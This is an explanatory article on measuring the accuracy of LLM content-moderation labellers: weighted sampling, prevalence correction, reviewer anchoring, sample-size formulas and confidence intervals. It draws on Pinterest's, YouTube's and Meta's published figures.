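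YouTube has used this approach to estimate the share of views that go to violating videos. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned, describes four groups based on a classifier's score and a fifth for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. YouTube adjusted the number of views it sampled from each group every day, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

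Barnett tested the method on a hypothetical population in which 0.2% of views were violating. The lowest-risk group had 80% of the views and received about half of the 4,000 labels, while the highest-risk group had 1% of the views and received 6% of the labels. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 labels to match that. Splitting the scored videos into eight groups instead of four reduced the standard error only to 0.052 percentage points.

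The same idea works for sensitivity. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a system that looks for paragraphs about wages, which are rare in its data. The researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups, weighted the results, and repeated this 1,000 times. Both this method and random sampling gave the right sensitivity on average, about 95%, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 with this method, compared with 0.034 with random sampling.

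Choosing items by score can also make error estimates less efficient. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared ways of estimating a classifier's overall error rate from few labels. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, choosing items by score alone was 8% less efficient than choosing them at random, while using the score within separate groups of similar items was 65% more efficient. On a small dataset of handwritten digits, however, the score alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 2.2 times for using the score within groups.

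### Pinterest's formula

Pinterest gives every item its own selection probability instead of sorting items into a few groups. Dobi and colleagues calculate a weight for each item:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the item received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε keeps even the lowest-scoring items eligible. An item's probability p of being picked in a given draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

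If both exponents are 0, every item is equally likely to be sampled. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, the chance depends only on views. Pinterest sets both to 1. An item with 10,000 views and a score of 0.02 then gets a weight of about 200, while one with 500 views and a score of 0.8 gets about 400. The second item is twice as likely to enter the sample, although it has far fewer views.

The estimate of prevalence then reverses this preference:

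prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Y is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the sampled items. With Pinterest's settings, C / p is roughly proportional to 1 / s, so the low-scoring item in the example counts 40 times as much as the high-scoring one.

In the daily prevalence estimate, Y comes from the LLM. Pinterest also sends a random part of the sample to human reviewers and uses their labels, with the same weights, to calculate the LLM's error rates. Sensitivity, for instance, is the sum of C / p over the violating items that the LLM flagged, divided by the sum of C / p over all violating items.

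### Effective sample size

Unequal weights have a cost, which Pinterest tracks with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ a)² / Σ a², where a = C / p

If 100 items all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 99, it is about 4, because that one item carries half of the total weight.

Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on a simulated population of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violating. Each simulated sample had 10,000 labels.

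| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Effective sample size | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.85 |
| 1 | about 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | about 800 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 |

Raising the exponent γ from 0, where Pinterest's sampling ignores the score, to 1 made the interval 46% narrower. Achieving the same reduction at γ = 0 would take more than three times as many labels. The share of violating items in the sample also rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. At γ = 4 the share reached 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and wider than at γ = 0, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

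Effective sample size is a poor guide on its own because it measures only how uneven the weights are. It would have favoured γ = 0. It also hardly changed when the researchers made the simulated risk score much less accurate, even though the interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Pinterest's dashboards show both the effective sample size and the number of violations found.

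In production, Pinterest found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items per label in three policy areas when it sampled by risk score and views instead of views alone. The increase in the simulation was smaller, at about fourfold. Finding more violations doesn't necessarily produce narrower intervals, as the result for γ = 4 shows.

### Counting posts or counting views

Meta and YouTube also sample by views. Meta does this because a violating post might have a million views or none, and counting posts would give both the same weight. Google's *Transparency Report* describes taking a sample of views and sending the videos to reviewers.

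If a platform publishes prevalence as a share of views, it needs error rates weighted by views too. Suppose 990 violating posts have 100 views each and the labeller catches 90% of them, while another 10 have 100,000 views each and it catches half. The labeller catches 89.6% of the 1,000 violating posts, but the posts it catches account for only 53.6% of the views of violating content. Using the 89.6% rate to correct a view-based statistic would leave out most of the missed views.

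Errors could well be concentrated in popular content. Dobi and colleagues note that risky posts with a large audience may be systematically harder to judge. Enforcement may add to this, since platforms remove easy cases early and difficult ones have more time to spread. Experts also need to check popular posts for false positives, because one wrongly flagged viral post can add more to measured prevalence than hundreds of obscure ones.

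For enforcement, the unweighted rates also matter, because wrongly removing a harmless post affects the user who posted it regardless of how many people saw it. The same sample can provide both kinds of rate, with each post weighted by 1 / p for rates per post and C / p for rates per view. The rates per post will be less precise if the sample contains few posts with small audiences.

A sample with known selection probabilities can also be reused. Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by country and by part of the app, so it can calculate separate figures for each without drawing new samples. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the daily samples to estimate what users see in about 100 product experiments at once. In roughly 300 audits, the 95% intervals for these estimates contained the figure from direct LLM labelling 92% of the time. Both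 methods rely on the same LLM labels, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right.

### Items with no chance of selection

Weighting can't make up for items that could never enter the sample. New posts can be missed because they may not have a risk score yet. YouTube puts such videos in their own group, and Pinterest gives them a typical score, such as the day's median. Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but exclude private messages. An error rate from that sample may not apply to private messages.

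If the labeller also removes posts, sampling by views will miss any that it removes before anyone sees them. The sample would then contain the posts it missed but few of those it caught, so its sensitivity would look too low. Platforms can avoid this by keeping a log of removed posts and sampling from that too.

When the items are sampled also matters. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025. Experts who reviewed posts from a single day that quarter when the bug wasn't active would have missed it. Sampling a few posts every day is more likely to include such a period, but may provide too few posts from it to measure the increase in false positives.

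### Hiding the labeller's answer

Experts should label each case before they see the LLM's label. Otherwise they may anchor on it and accept a label they would not have chosen on their own. Their agreement with the LLM would then partly reflect the influence of its label on them, as well as its accuracy.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw tags suggested by an LLM, while others saw no suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the tags of people who had seen no suggestions, but the same output scored 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For Meta's Llama model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

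Taking a majority vote didn't remove the influence of GPT-4's suggested tags, because all five people had seen the same ones. People working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while those who saw the tags applied it to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this, and the suggestions didn't save time.

Policy specialists may be less swayed than this experiment suggests, because its themes were open to interpretation and, according to Schroeder and colleagues, domain experts might anchor less. But experts can still rely too much on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this in medical diagnosis, to a degree that varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research with the same finding for human content moderators. It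 remains uncertain how strongly specialists would anchor when checking a labeller, but hiding the labeller's answer from them takes little effort.

Even moderate anchoring could change the two-stratum result considerably. Suppose the experts see the labeller's answers and therefore accept half the errors they would otherwise have caught. They confirm 450 of the 500 flagged items instead of 400, and find one violation among the unflagged items instead of two. Estimated precision and sensitivity both rise from 80% to 90%, although the labeller is no better.

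To keep experts from knowing the labeller's answers, a platform can hide the label, the reason and the risk score, and mix flagged and unflagged items in one queue. If experts know that a queue contains only flagged items, they know the labeller flagged each one, even if the label is hidden.

The LLM's answer can be useful once experts have recorded their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels text by attributes of the speaker, showed annotators the model's output only at that point. In several cases the model had correctly identified something the annotators had overlooked, such as a remark about vegetarian food.

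But if experts then reconsider only the items on which they and the labeller disagree, the labeller's score can only go up. On a yes-or-no question, every label they change becomes the labeller's answer, while errors shared by the experts and the labeller stay hidden. To catch these, experts should also review a random sample of the agreements, weighted like any other part of the validation sample.

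## How many expert labels are needed?

An expert label is worth paying for if it can change a decision. A platform may need to know whether a classifier's sensitivity is above 85% before launching it. A team that publishes prevalence may need to know whether the false positive rate is 0.1% or 0.2%, and a team that watches for drift needs to know whether either rate has moved. These decisions require very different numbers of labels, so it makes sense to identify the decision before setting the budget.

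Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers who validate LLM ratings against human ones typically don't justify their sample size. Medical researchers have often done the same. In *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, Malhotra and Indrayan (2010) cite a survey of 40 articles on diagnostic accuracy in leading eye journals, which found that only one article reported a sample size calculation.

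### From a margin to a number of items

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p, measured on n items, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The part after the ± sign is the margin, L. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / L²

Estimating a sensitivity near 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139, violating items. A uniform sample also includes non-violating items, so Malhotra and Indrayan divide this number by the prevalence of violations to get the total sample size.

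| Margin on a sensitivity of 90% | Violating items | Uniform reviews at 5% prevalence | Uniform reviews at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 700 | 7,000 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 27,800 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 7,700 | 77,000 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 17,300 | 173,000 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of items experts must label. The last two columns are averages, so about half of all samples of 27,800 items would contain fewer than 139 violations. For a 90% chance of finding at least 139, experts would have to review about 31,000 items.

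Non-violating (clean) items are plentiful, but the false positive rate must be estimated within a far smaller margin than sensitivity. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a test for respiratory infections, provides a contrast from medicine. With 10% of patients infected and a margin of 5 points, estimating a sensitivity of 90% takes 1,383 patients, while estimating a specificity of 95% takes only 82. That margin would be useless for a content labeller's false positive rate, because at 0.5% prevalence a rate of 5% means 11 false alarms for every violation caught. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% within 0.05 points takes about 15,400 clean items.

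### When the counts are small

The textbook interval relies on a bell-curve approximation that works badly for rare events. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, a 95% interval from 591 items contains it 94.5% of the time, but one from 592 items contains it only 79.2% of the time. About 15% of samples contain exactly one event, and with the extra item, the interval from such a sample ends just below 0.5% and misses the true rate.

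More ordinary rates suffer too, though less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 100 questions with true accuracies anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the textbook 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It shifts the estimate slightly towards 50% and never extends below 0 or above 100%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.

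| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 violating items flagged | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 125 of 139 violating items flagged | 85% to 95% | 84% to 94% | 84% to 94% |
| 3 of 3,000 clean items flagged | −0.01% to 0.21% | 0.03% to 0.29% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 0 of 3,000 clean items flagged | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.13% | 0% to 0.12% |

In the last row the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 3,000 items are enough to rule out false positives entirely. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With zero false positives in 3,000 clean items, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.1%. The exact limit in the table is slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.

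The rule of three assumes that experts would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for the side effects of drugs, tells readers to ask how thorough the search for them was. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for missed errors in their sample sizes. They wanted to rule out flaws in 5% or more of the transcripts from an AI test, which requires 60 flawless transcripts under the rule. Because they assumed that human graders notice only 80% of flaws, they raised the number to about 75. If experts notice only 80% of a labeller's false alarms, a requirement of 3,000 clean items likewise rises to 3,750.

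All these formulas also treat the items as independent. But posts from one spam campaign resemble each other, so a labeller that misses one will probably miss the rest. If 139 violating items came in batches of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each batch, they would give only about as much information as 46 independent items. Sampling one item per campaign avoids most of this loss.

General rules of thumb can recommend far too few labels when violations are rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises at least 30 human labels per condition. At 0.5% prevalence, a random sample of 30 posts has an 86% chance of containing no violations. Even with 30 violating posts, a classifier that flagged 27 of them would have a 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity of 74% to 97%.

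### The cost of detecting a change

Comparing a labeller's sensitivity in March with its sensitivity in June takes more labels than measuring it once, because both estimates are uncertain. For two independent samples of equal size, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that four out of five such comparisons would detect a change from p₁ to p₂.

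| Change | Items in each sample |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 680 violating |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 200 violating |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | 60 violating |
| False positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 clean |
| False positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 clean |

At 0.5% prevalence, finding 680 violating items in each of two uniform samples would take about 272,000 reviews in total. A platform with a smaller budget can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest change that its samples would detect with 80% power. With 139 violating items in each sample, this is a fall in sensitivity of about 12 points, from 90% to 78%. The same samples would detect a fall to 85% only about one time in four.

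Comparing two classifiers on the same items can require many fewer expert labels than testing them on separate items. This works for testing a new model version against the old one, but not for testing whether a classifier handles June's posts worse than March's, because the two months contain different posts.

### Dividing labels between violating and clean items

Experts need to label violating items to check for harm the classifier misses, but mostly clean items to check a published prevalence figure.

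Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows why. They study LLMs that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the mathematics is the same for violating and non-violating posts. Suppose a platform uses the labeller's error rates to correct its measured prevalence, and has so many LLM labels that their own sampling error is negligible. The variance of the corrected figure is then

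((1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r) / m₁) / J²

Here θ is the prevalence, f is the false positive rate and r is the sensitivity. The numbers of expert-labeled clean and violating items are m₀ and m₁. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate, and Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for low counts.

At a prevalence of 0.5%, the factor for sensitivity, θ², is 0.000025 and the factor for the false positive rate, (1 − θ)², is 0.99, so uncertainty about sensitivity has little effect. Dobi and colleagues therefore size Pinterest's validation budgets "on the negative side". Fiedler (2026) emphasizes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting for a weak labeller takes many more expert labels because of the division by J². Other things being equal, halving J from 0.9 to 0.45 quadruples the number of expert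 labels needed.

Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot:

1. Experts label a few items of each kind, for example 10 violating and 10 clean.
2. The platform estimates sensitivity and specificity from the pilot, adding one success and one failure to each count so that neither estimate is exactly 100%.
3. It divides the false positive rate by the miss rate to get an error ratio, κ.
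4. From a total budget of m labels, it assigns m / (1 + (1/p − 1) × √κ) to violating items, where p is the share of all items that the labeller flags. The rest go to clean items.
5. If this gives either kind fewer labels than it had in the pilot, the platform raises that number to the pilot size.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the LLM has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and flags 30% of items. They estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labels, split equally between positive and negative items. However, their formula gives an interval of 0 to 0.13 for 100 labels of each type, and the width falls below 0.1 only at about 180 of each, so they may mean 200 of each. Their algorithm would assign four-fifths of the labels to negative items, on which the LLM errs more, and so narrow the interval without more labels.

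We can learn little about rare violations from the example. An LLM that wrongly flags 30% of clean items would flag 30% of a collection with no violations, so the corrected estimate is zero. An interval of 0 to 10% would be too wide to be useful to a platform whose true prevalence is 0.5%.

For a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate at that prevalence, the algorithm would ideally assign 52 of 1,000 labels to violating items and 948 to clean ones. But a pilot of 10 clean items will almost certainly contain no false positives, and step 2 then estimates the false positive rate as 1 in 12, or 8%. If the labeller also catches 9 of the 10 violating items, the algorithm assigns 10 labels to violating items and 990 to clean ones. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider optimal allocation generally impractical for monitoring because estimating the variances already takes many labels.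 With violations this rare, a platform can skip the pilot and assign most labels to clean items.

Estimating the false positive rate takes far fewer expert labels if experts sample flagged posts separately, because the platform already knows how many posts the labeller flagged. Suppose the same labeller processes a million posts and flags 5,495, of which 4,500 violate the policy and 995 do not. Experts could estimate the false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points by reviewing about 70 random flagged posts, rather than 15,400 clean posts. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would still take about 25,000 random reviews of unflagged posts, or perhaps half that with a good risk score.

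### Expert labels and LLM labels

LLM labels are cheap enough that a platform can buy hundreds of thousands of them, which makes the measured prevalence more stable from day to day. The platform still needs expert labels to estimate how far that measurement is from the true prevalence.

Dobi and colleagues report the smallest change that Pinterest can typically detect with 80% power in each of three policy areas. The changes are relative, so a 6% change could be a rise from 0.50% to 0.53%.

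| Policy area | LLM labels per day | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C detects the smallest change with the fewest labels, because the areas differ in prevalence and in the quality of the models involved. For planning, Pinterest compares one seven-day average with another:

minimum detectable change ≈ 0.76 × h / θ

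where h is the margin of a single day's estimate. With a prevalence of 0.5% and a daily margin of 0.04 points, this comes to about 6%. Simple random sampling would take about 120,000 labels a day to reach that margin, and weighted sampling fewer. The formula is a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days would raise the minimum detectable change by 23%, so Pinterest also checks it against past data.

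Collecting more LLM labels makes a prevalence estimate more precise but doesn't remove bias caused by the labeller's errors. If the labeller's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, measured prevalence rises by 9% even though users see no more violations. Comparing two random samples of about 355 flagged posts would detect this rise in the false positive rate with 80% power. Dobi and colleagues say that labelling quality and shifts in topic often cause more short-term variation than sampling does, and they recommend better prompts and targeted human checks to fix poor labelling.

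According to Kim, how far LLM labels can replace expert labels in a study that uses both depends on R², the squared correlation between them. If the study would need n expert labels without an LLM, no number of LLM labels can reduce that below n × (1 − R²). For example, with an R² of 0.7, adding 2,000 LLM labels reduces the number of expert labels needed from 200 to 65, and the minimum is 60.

A labeller that looks good can still have a low R². The table shows how many randomly sampled items experts must review to estimate a prevalence of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, given unlimited LLM labels and a sensitivity of 90%.

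| Use of the expert labels | False positive rate 1% (R² = 0.28) | False positive rate 0.1% (R² = 0.74) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate prevalence directly, without the LLM | 19,100 | 19,100 |
| Estimate the labeller's error rates and correct its figure | 50,000 | 6,900 |
| Combine both, with Kim's method | 13,800 | 5,000 |

With a false positive rate of 1%, correcting the LLM's estimate takes more expert labels than using expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven LLMs on people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of the corrected estimates had a lower variance than the estimate from human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests improving the LLM or dropping its labels if R² is below 0.2.

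### A budget for one policy

For example, violations of a policy might have a prevalence of 0.5%, and a labeller might have shown 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate in early tests. The platform will launch the labeller only if the whole Wilson interval for its sensitivity on the gold set lies above 85%. A gold set with 139 violating items gives a margin of about 5 points, which is too wide for this decision because a labeller with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only about a third of the time. With 400 violating items, it would pass about 85% of the time.

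| Purpose | Expert reviews | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch:** gold set candidates, half of them violating | 800 | Sensitivity on 400 violating items, within about 3 points |
| **Launch:** random flagged posts from a trial run | 300 | Live false positive rate, within about 0.02 points |
| **Launch:** random unflagged posts from the same run | 1,500 | Whether live sensitivity is far below the gold set result |
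| **Monitoring:** 100 flagged posts a week for 13 weeks | 1,300 | A rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15% between two four-week periods |
| **Monitoring:** 200 unflagged posts a week for 13 weeks | 2,600 | A very large fall in live sensitivity |
| **Reserve:** two alarms, with 400 fresh candidates each | 800 | A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% |
| **Total for the first quarter** | **7,300** | |

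Each later quarter requires 4,700 expert reviews if the labeller and the policy stay the same. Rerunning the labeller on the gold set adds no further reviews.

Candidates for the gold set should come from user reports, other classifiers and similar sources, not from the labeller's own flags. Items that engineers used to tune the prompt don't count towards the 400, because the labeller's score on them will be too high.

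The 1,500 unflagged posts are the weakest part of the review budget. If the labeller has 90% sensitivity on live content, a sample of this size will contain no misses about half the time. Finding no misses would show only that live sensitivity is probably at least 69%. A platform that needs a more precise estimate has to review thousands more unflagged posts, preferably those with high risk scores.

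The platform keeps a reserve of expert labels because an alarm may concern a kind of post that the gold set lacks. For each alarm, the reserve covers about 200 new violating items. Comparing these with the original 400 gives an 88% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80%, provided both sets come from the same kinds of sources. If no alarm occurs, the platform can use the reserve to update the gold set.

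The table counts one expert decision per item. Pinterest launches a prevalence metric only after comparing the LLM with the majority of three human labels. Reviewing every item three times would raise the 2,600 launch reviews to 7,800. Rechecking only the items marked as violating would add far fewer reviews.

A platform with ten policies can't assume that one set of labels will work for all of them. Fiedler tested an LLM that graded two other models' answers to the same biology questions. The grader's J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, so applying the error rates from one to the other would have badly distorted the results. Policies that are rarely violated are also harder to check. If 0.05% of posts violate a policy, a sample of 1,500 unflagged posts would probably contain no misses even if the labeller missed half of all violations.

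## What error rates do platforms report?

Pinterest and Meta have both published results from such checks. Pinterest compared individual LLMs with human reviewers but released only the differences between them. Meta publishes an absolute figure, but it covers the company's whole enforcement system and includes only content the system acted on.

### Pinterest's first comparison

Tian and colleagues scored eight combinations of model and prompt on Pinterest's gold set for adult content. They reported each result as the percentage-point difference from a single review by a trained reviewer who was not a policy expert. Engineers had tuned one prompt to minimize false positives ("min FPR") and another to balance false positives and false negatives.

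| Labeller | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +4.0 | −2.8 | +2.5 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +13.5 | +16.5 | −8.2 | +3.1 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, min FPR | −10.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −6.8 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | +9.0 | +20.0 | −10.9 | −0.5 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | +6.6 | +18.9 | −10.8 | −1.5 | −12.3 |
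| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | +22.5 | +47.7 | −19.8 | −0.5 | −25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, min FPR | +19.5 | +43.5 | −19.0 | −1.0 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced | +22.6 | +57.2 | −23.0 | −2.7 | −34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, min FPR | +17.3 | +39.9 | −18.1 | −1.2 | −22.6 |

GPT-5's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the balanced prompt, it caught more violations than the human reviewer but also raised more false alarms. With the other prompt, it caught fewer violations than the reviewer and raised about as many false alarms. Changing the prompt barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose false positive rate stayed more than 40 percentage points above the reviewer's.

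Tian and colleagues conclude that the LLMs are on par with a single non-expert human. Most of the LLMs roughly match the single review on F1, but all eight had a lower J. The paper's example of a launch criterion is that a prompt might need to beat the human reviewer's J by 5%, which no LLM in the table did.

Engineers developed the prompts by testing them repeatedly against the gold set, so the LLMs' scores may be somewhat too high. On the other hand, Tian and colleagues say that Pinterest's production systems combine several models, so the single-model results do not represent how those systems perform.

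### Working out the absolute rates

The paper gives no absolute error rates, but its differences are enough to estimate them. The change in accuracy depends on v, the share of the gold set that violates the policy:

change in accuracy = v × change in sensitivity − (1 − v) × change in false positive rate

For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the balanced prompt, accuracy fell by 6.9 points. Solving −6.9 = 22.5v − 47.7(1 − v), where v is the share of the gold set that violates the policy, gives v ≈ 0.58. The other LLMs' results give almost the same value.

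The reviewer's sensitivity and false positive rate can be calculated from the changes in precision and in the share of unflagged items that are harmless. Values of about 75% and 13%, respectively, reproduce all of these changes to within half a percentage point. At those rates, for example, the reviewer's precision would be 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 69%, which matches the published drop of about 20 points.

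| Labeller | Implied sensitivity | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single human review | 75% | 13% |
| Majority of three human reviews | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-5, balanced | 89% | 30% |
| GPT-5, min FPR | 65% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | 84% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | 98% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently flagged 61% of the harmless items, compared with 13% for the human reviewer. Both rates would presumably be far lower on live content, where most posts are nothing like adult content.

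The gold set's mix of violating and harmless items also makes the LLMs look closer to the reviewer than they would be on the platform. Dobi and colleagues cite internal evaluations in which the LLM came within about 3.2% of human accuracy and 0.5% of human F1. The same two numbers appear in the GPT-4.1 results of Tian and colleagues, where the false positive rate was 20 points above the reviewer's. For every 100 items in the gold set, GPT-4.1 caught about 5 more violations than the reviewer and raised about 8 more false alarms. These differences largely cancelled out in the gold set, but they would not at a prevalence of 0.5%, because harmless posts would outnumber violating ones by 199 to 1.

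### Pinterest's second comparison

Dobi and colleagues later tested newer models in two policy areas, which they call A and B. They again used a gold set labelled by specialists as the reference and a single review by a trained non-expert as the baseline. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Labeller | A: sensitivity | A: false positive rate | A: F1 | B: sensitivity | B: false positive rate | B: F1 |
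|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5, baseline prompt | −8.4 | +4.5 | −8.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, full policy document | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
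| Majority of three LLM labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The false positive rates were much closer to the reviewer's than in the earlier comparison. Newer models may explain only part of this, because the policies, prompts and gold sets also differed. Sensitivity still varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's in area A, and about 16 points higher than GPT-5.4's in area B. Dobi and colleagues cite this spread as the reason to test every model update on a gold set.

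The prompts differed between the two areas, so these results don't rank the models in general. In area A, engineers had tuned the prompts to minimize false positives. In area B, they used a production prompt that specialists had not yet reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed many more violations in area A, perhaps because it followed the stricter prompts more closely. The amount of policy text also mattered. With the complete policy document, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 10 points higher than in its high-reasoning run, and its false positive rate was 5 points higher.

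A majority vote of three LLMs came within 1.8 F1 points of the single human review in area A and 0.6 points in area B. The vote had a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate than the average of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Dobi and colleagues attribute this to the vote removing errors made by only one model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless had a higher F1 and a higher J than the vote in both areas. The vote may still be better for measuring prevalence, because it raised fewer false alarms. In area A, its false positive rate was 6 points lower than Gemini's and its sensitivity was 9 points lower. Among 100,000 posts of which 500 violate the policy, the vote would miss 45 more violations but raise 5,970 fewer false alarms. Even if the gap in false positive rates were a hundred times smaller on live posts, the vote would still raise about 60 fewer false alarms.

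The majority of three human reviews outscored the LLM votes by 5.2 F1 points in area A and 3.3 in area B. This is the more relevant comparison for Pinterest, which used the majority of three human labels to measure prevalence before it switched to LLMs. The switch lost some quality, but Tian and colleagues report that it made labelling more than 30 times cheaper and 10 times faster.

Neither comparison includes confidence intervals or the number of gold items, so the smallest differences may be noise. If a gold set had 400 violating items and two labellers disagreed on 15% of them, the difference in their sensitivities would have a margin of error of almost 4 points. The wide gaps between models would exceed that margin, but the 0.6-point gap between the LLM vote and the single human review in area B could be due to chance.

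### Meta's precision figure

In late 2025, Meta started publishing its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. It reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of that year. By the end of the first half of 2026, it reported averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

These figures combine decisions by Meta's LLMs, older classifiers and human reviewers, so they can't be used to measure the LLMs' accuracy. They cover most of Meta's enforcement actions, though Meta says it is still working to represent every part of its platforms.

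The overall figure also depends mainly on the policies with the most removals. Meta says it removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter from Facebook for spam, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If Meta removed 300 million items for spam with 92% precision and 8 million for violence and incitement with 60% precision, overall precision would be 91%, even though 40% of the removals for violence and incitement would be wrong.

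Meta avoids this problem by measuring precision separately for each type of harm when it counts wrongful removals. It multiplies each type's share of mistakes by its number of removals, then adds up the results. In the example, this gives 3.2 million wrongful removals for violence, while applying the overall precision to the same 8 million items would give 0.7 million. When a category has too few samples for a reliable estimate, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, so the figures for its smallest categories may be the least reliable.

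Precision can also improve because a platform enforces less. Suppose a platform with 1,000 violating posts correctly removes 900 of them and wrongly removes 130 harmless posts. Its precision is 87%. If it then acts only on clearer cases, it might correctly remove 600 posts and wrongly remove 52. Precision rises to 92%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. Instagram's precision rose by a similar amount between late 2025 and mid-2026, but precision alone can't show whether its sensitivity rose or fell.

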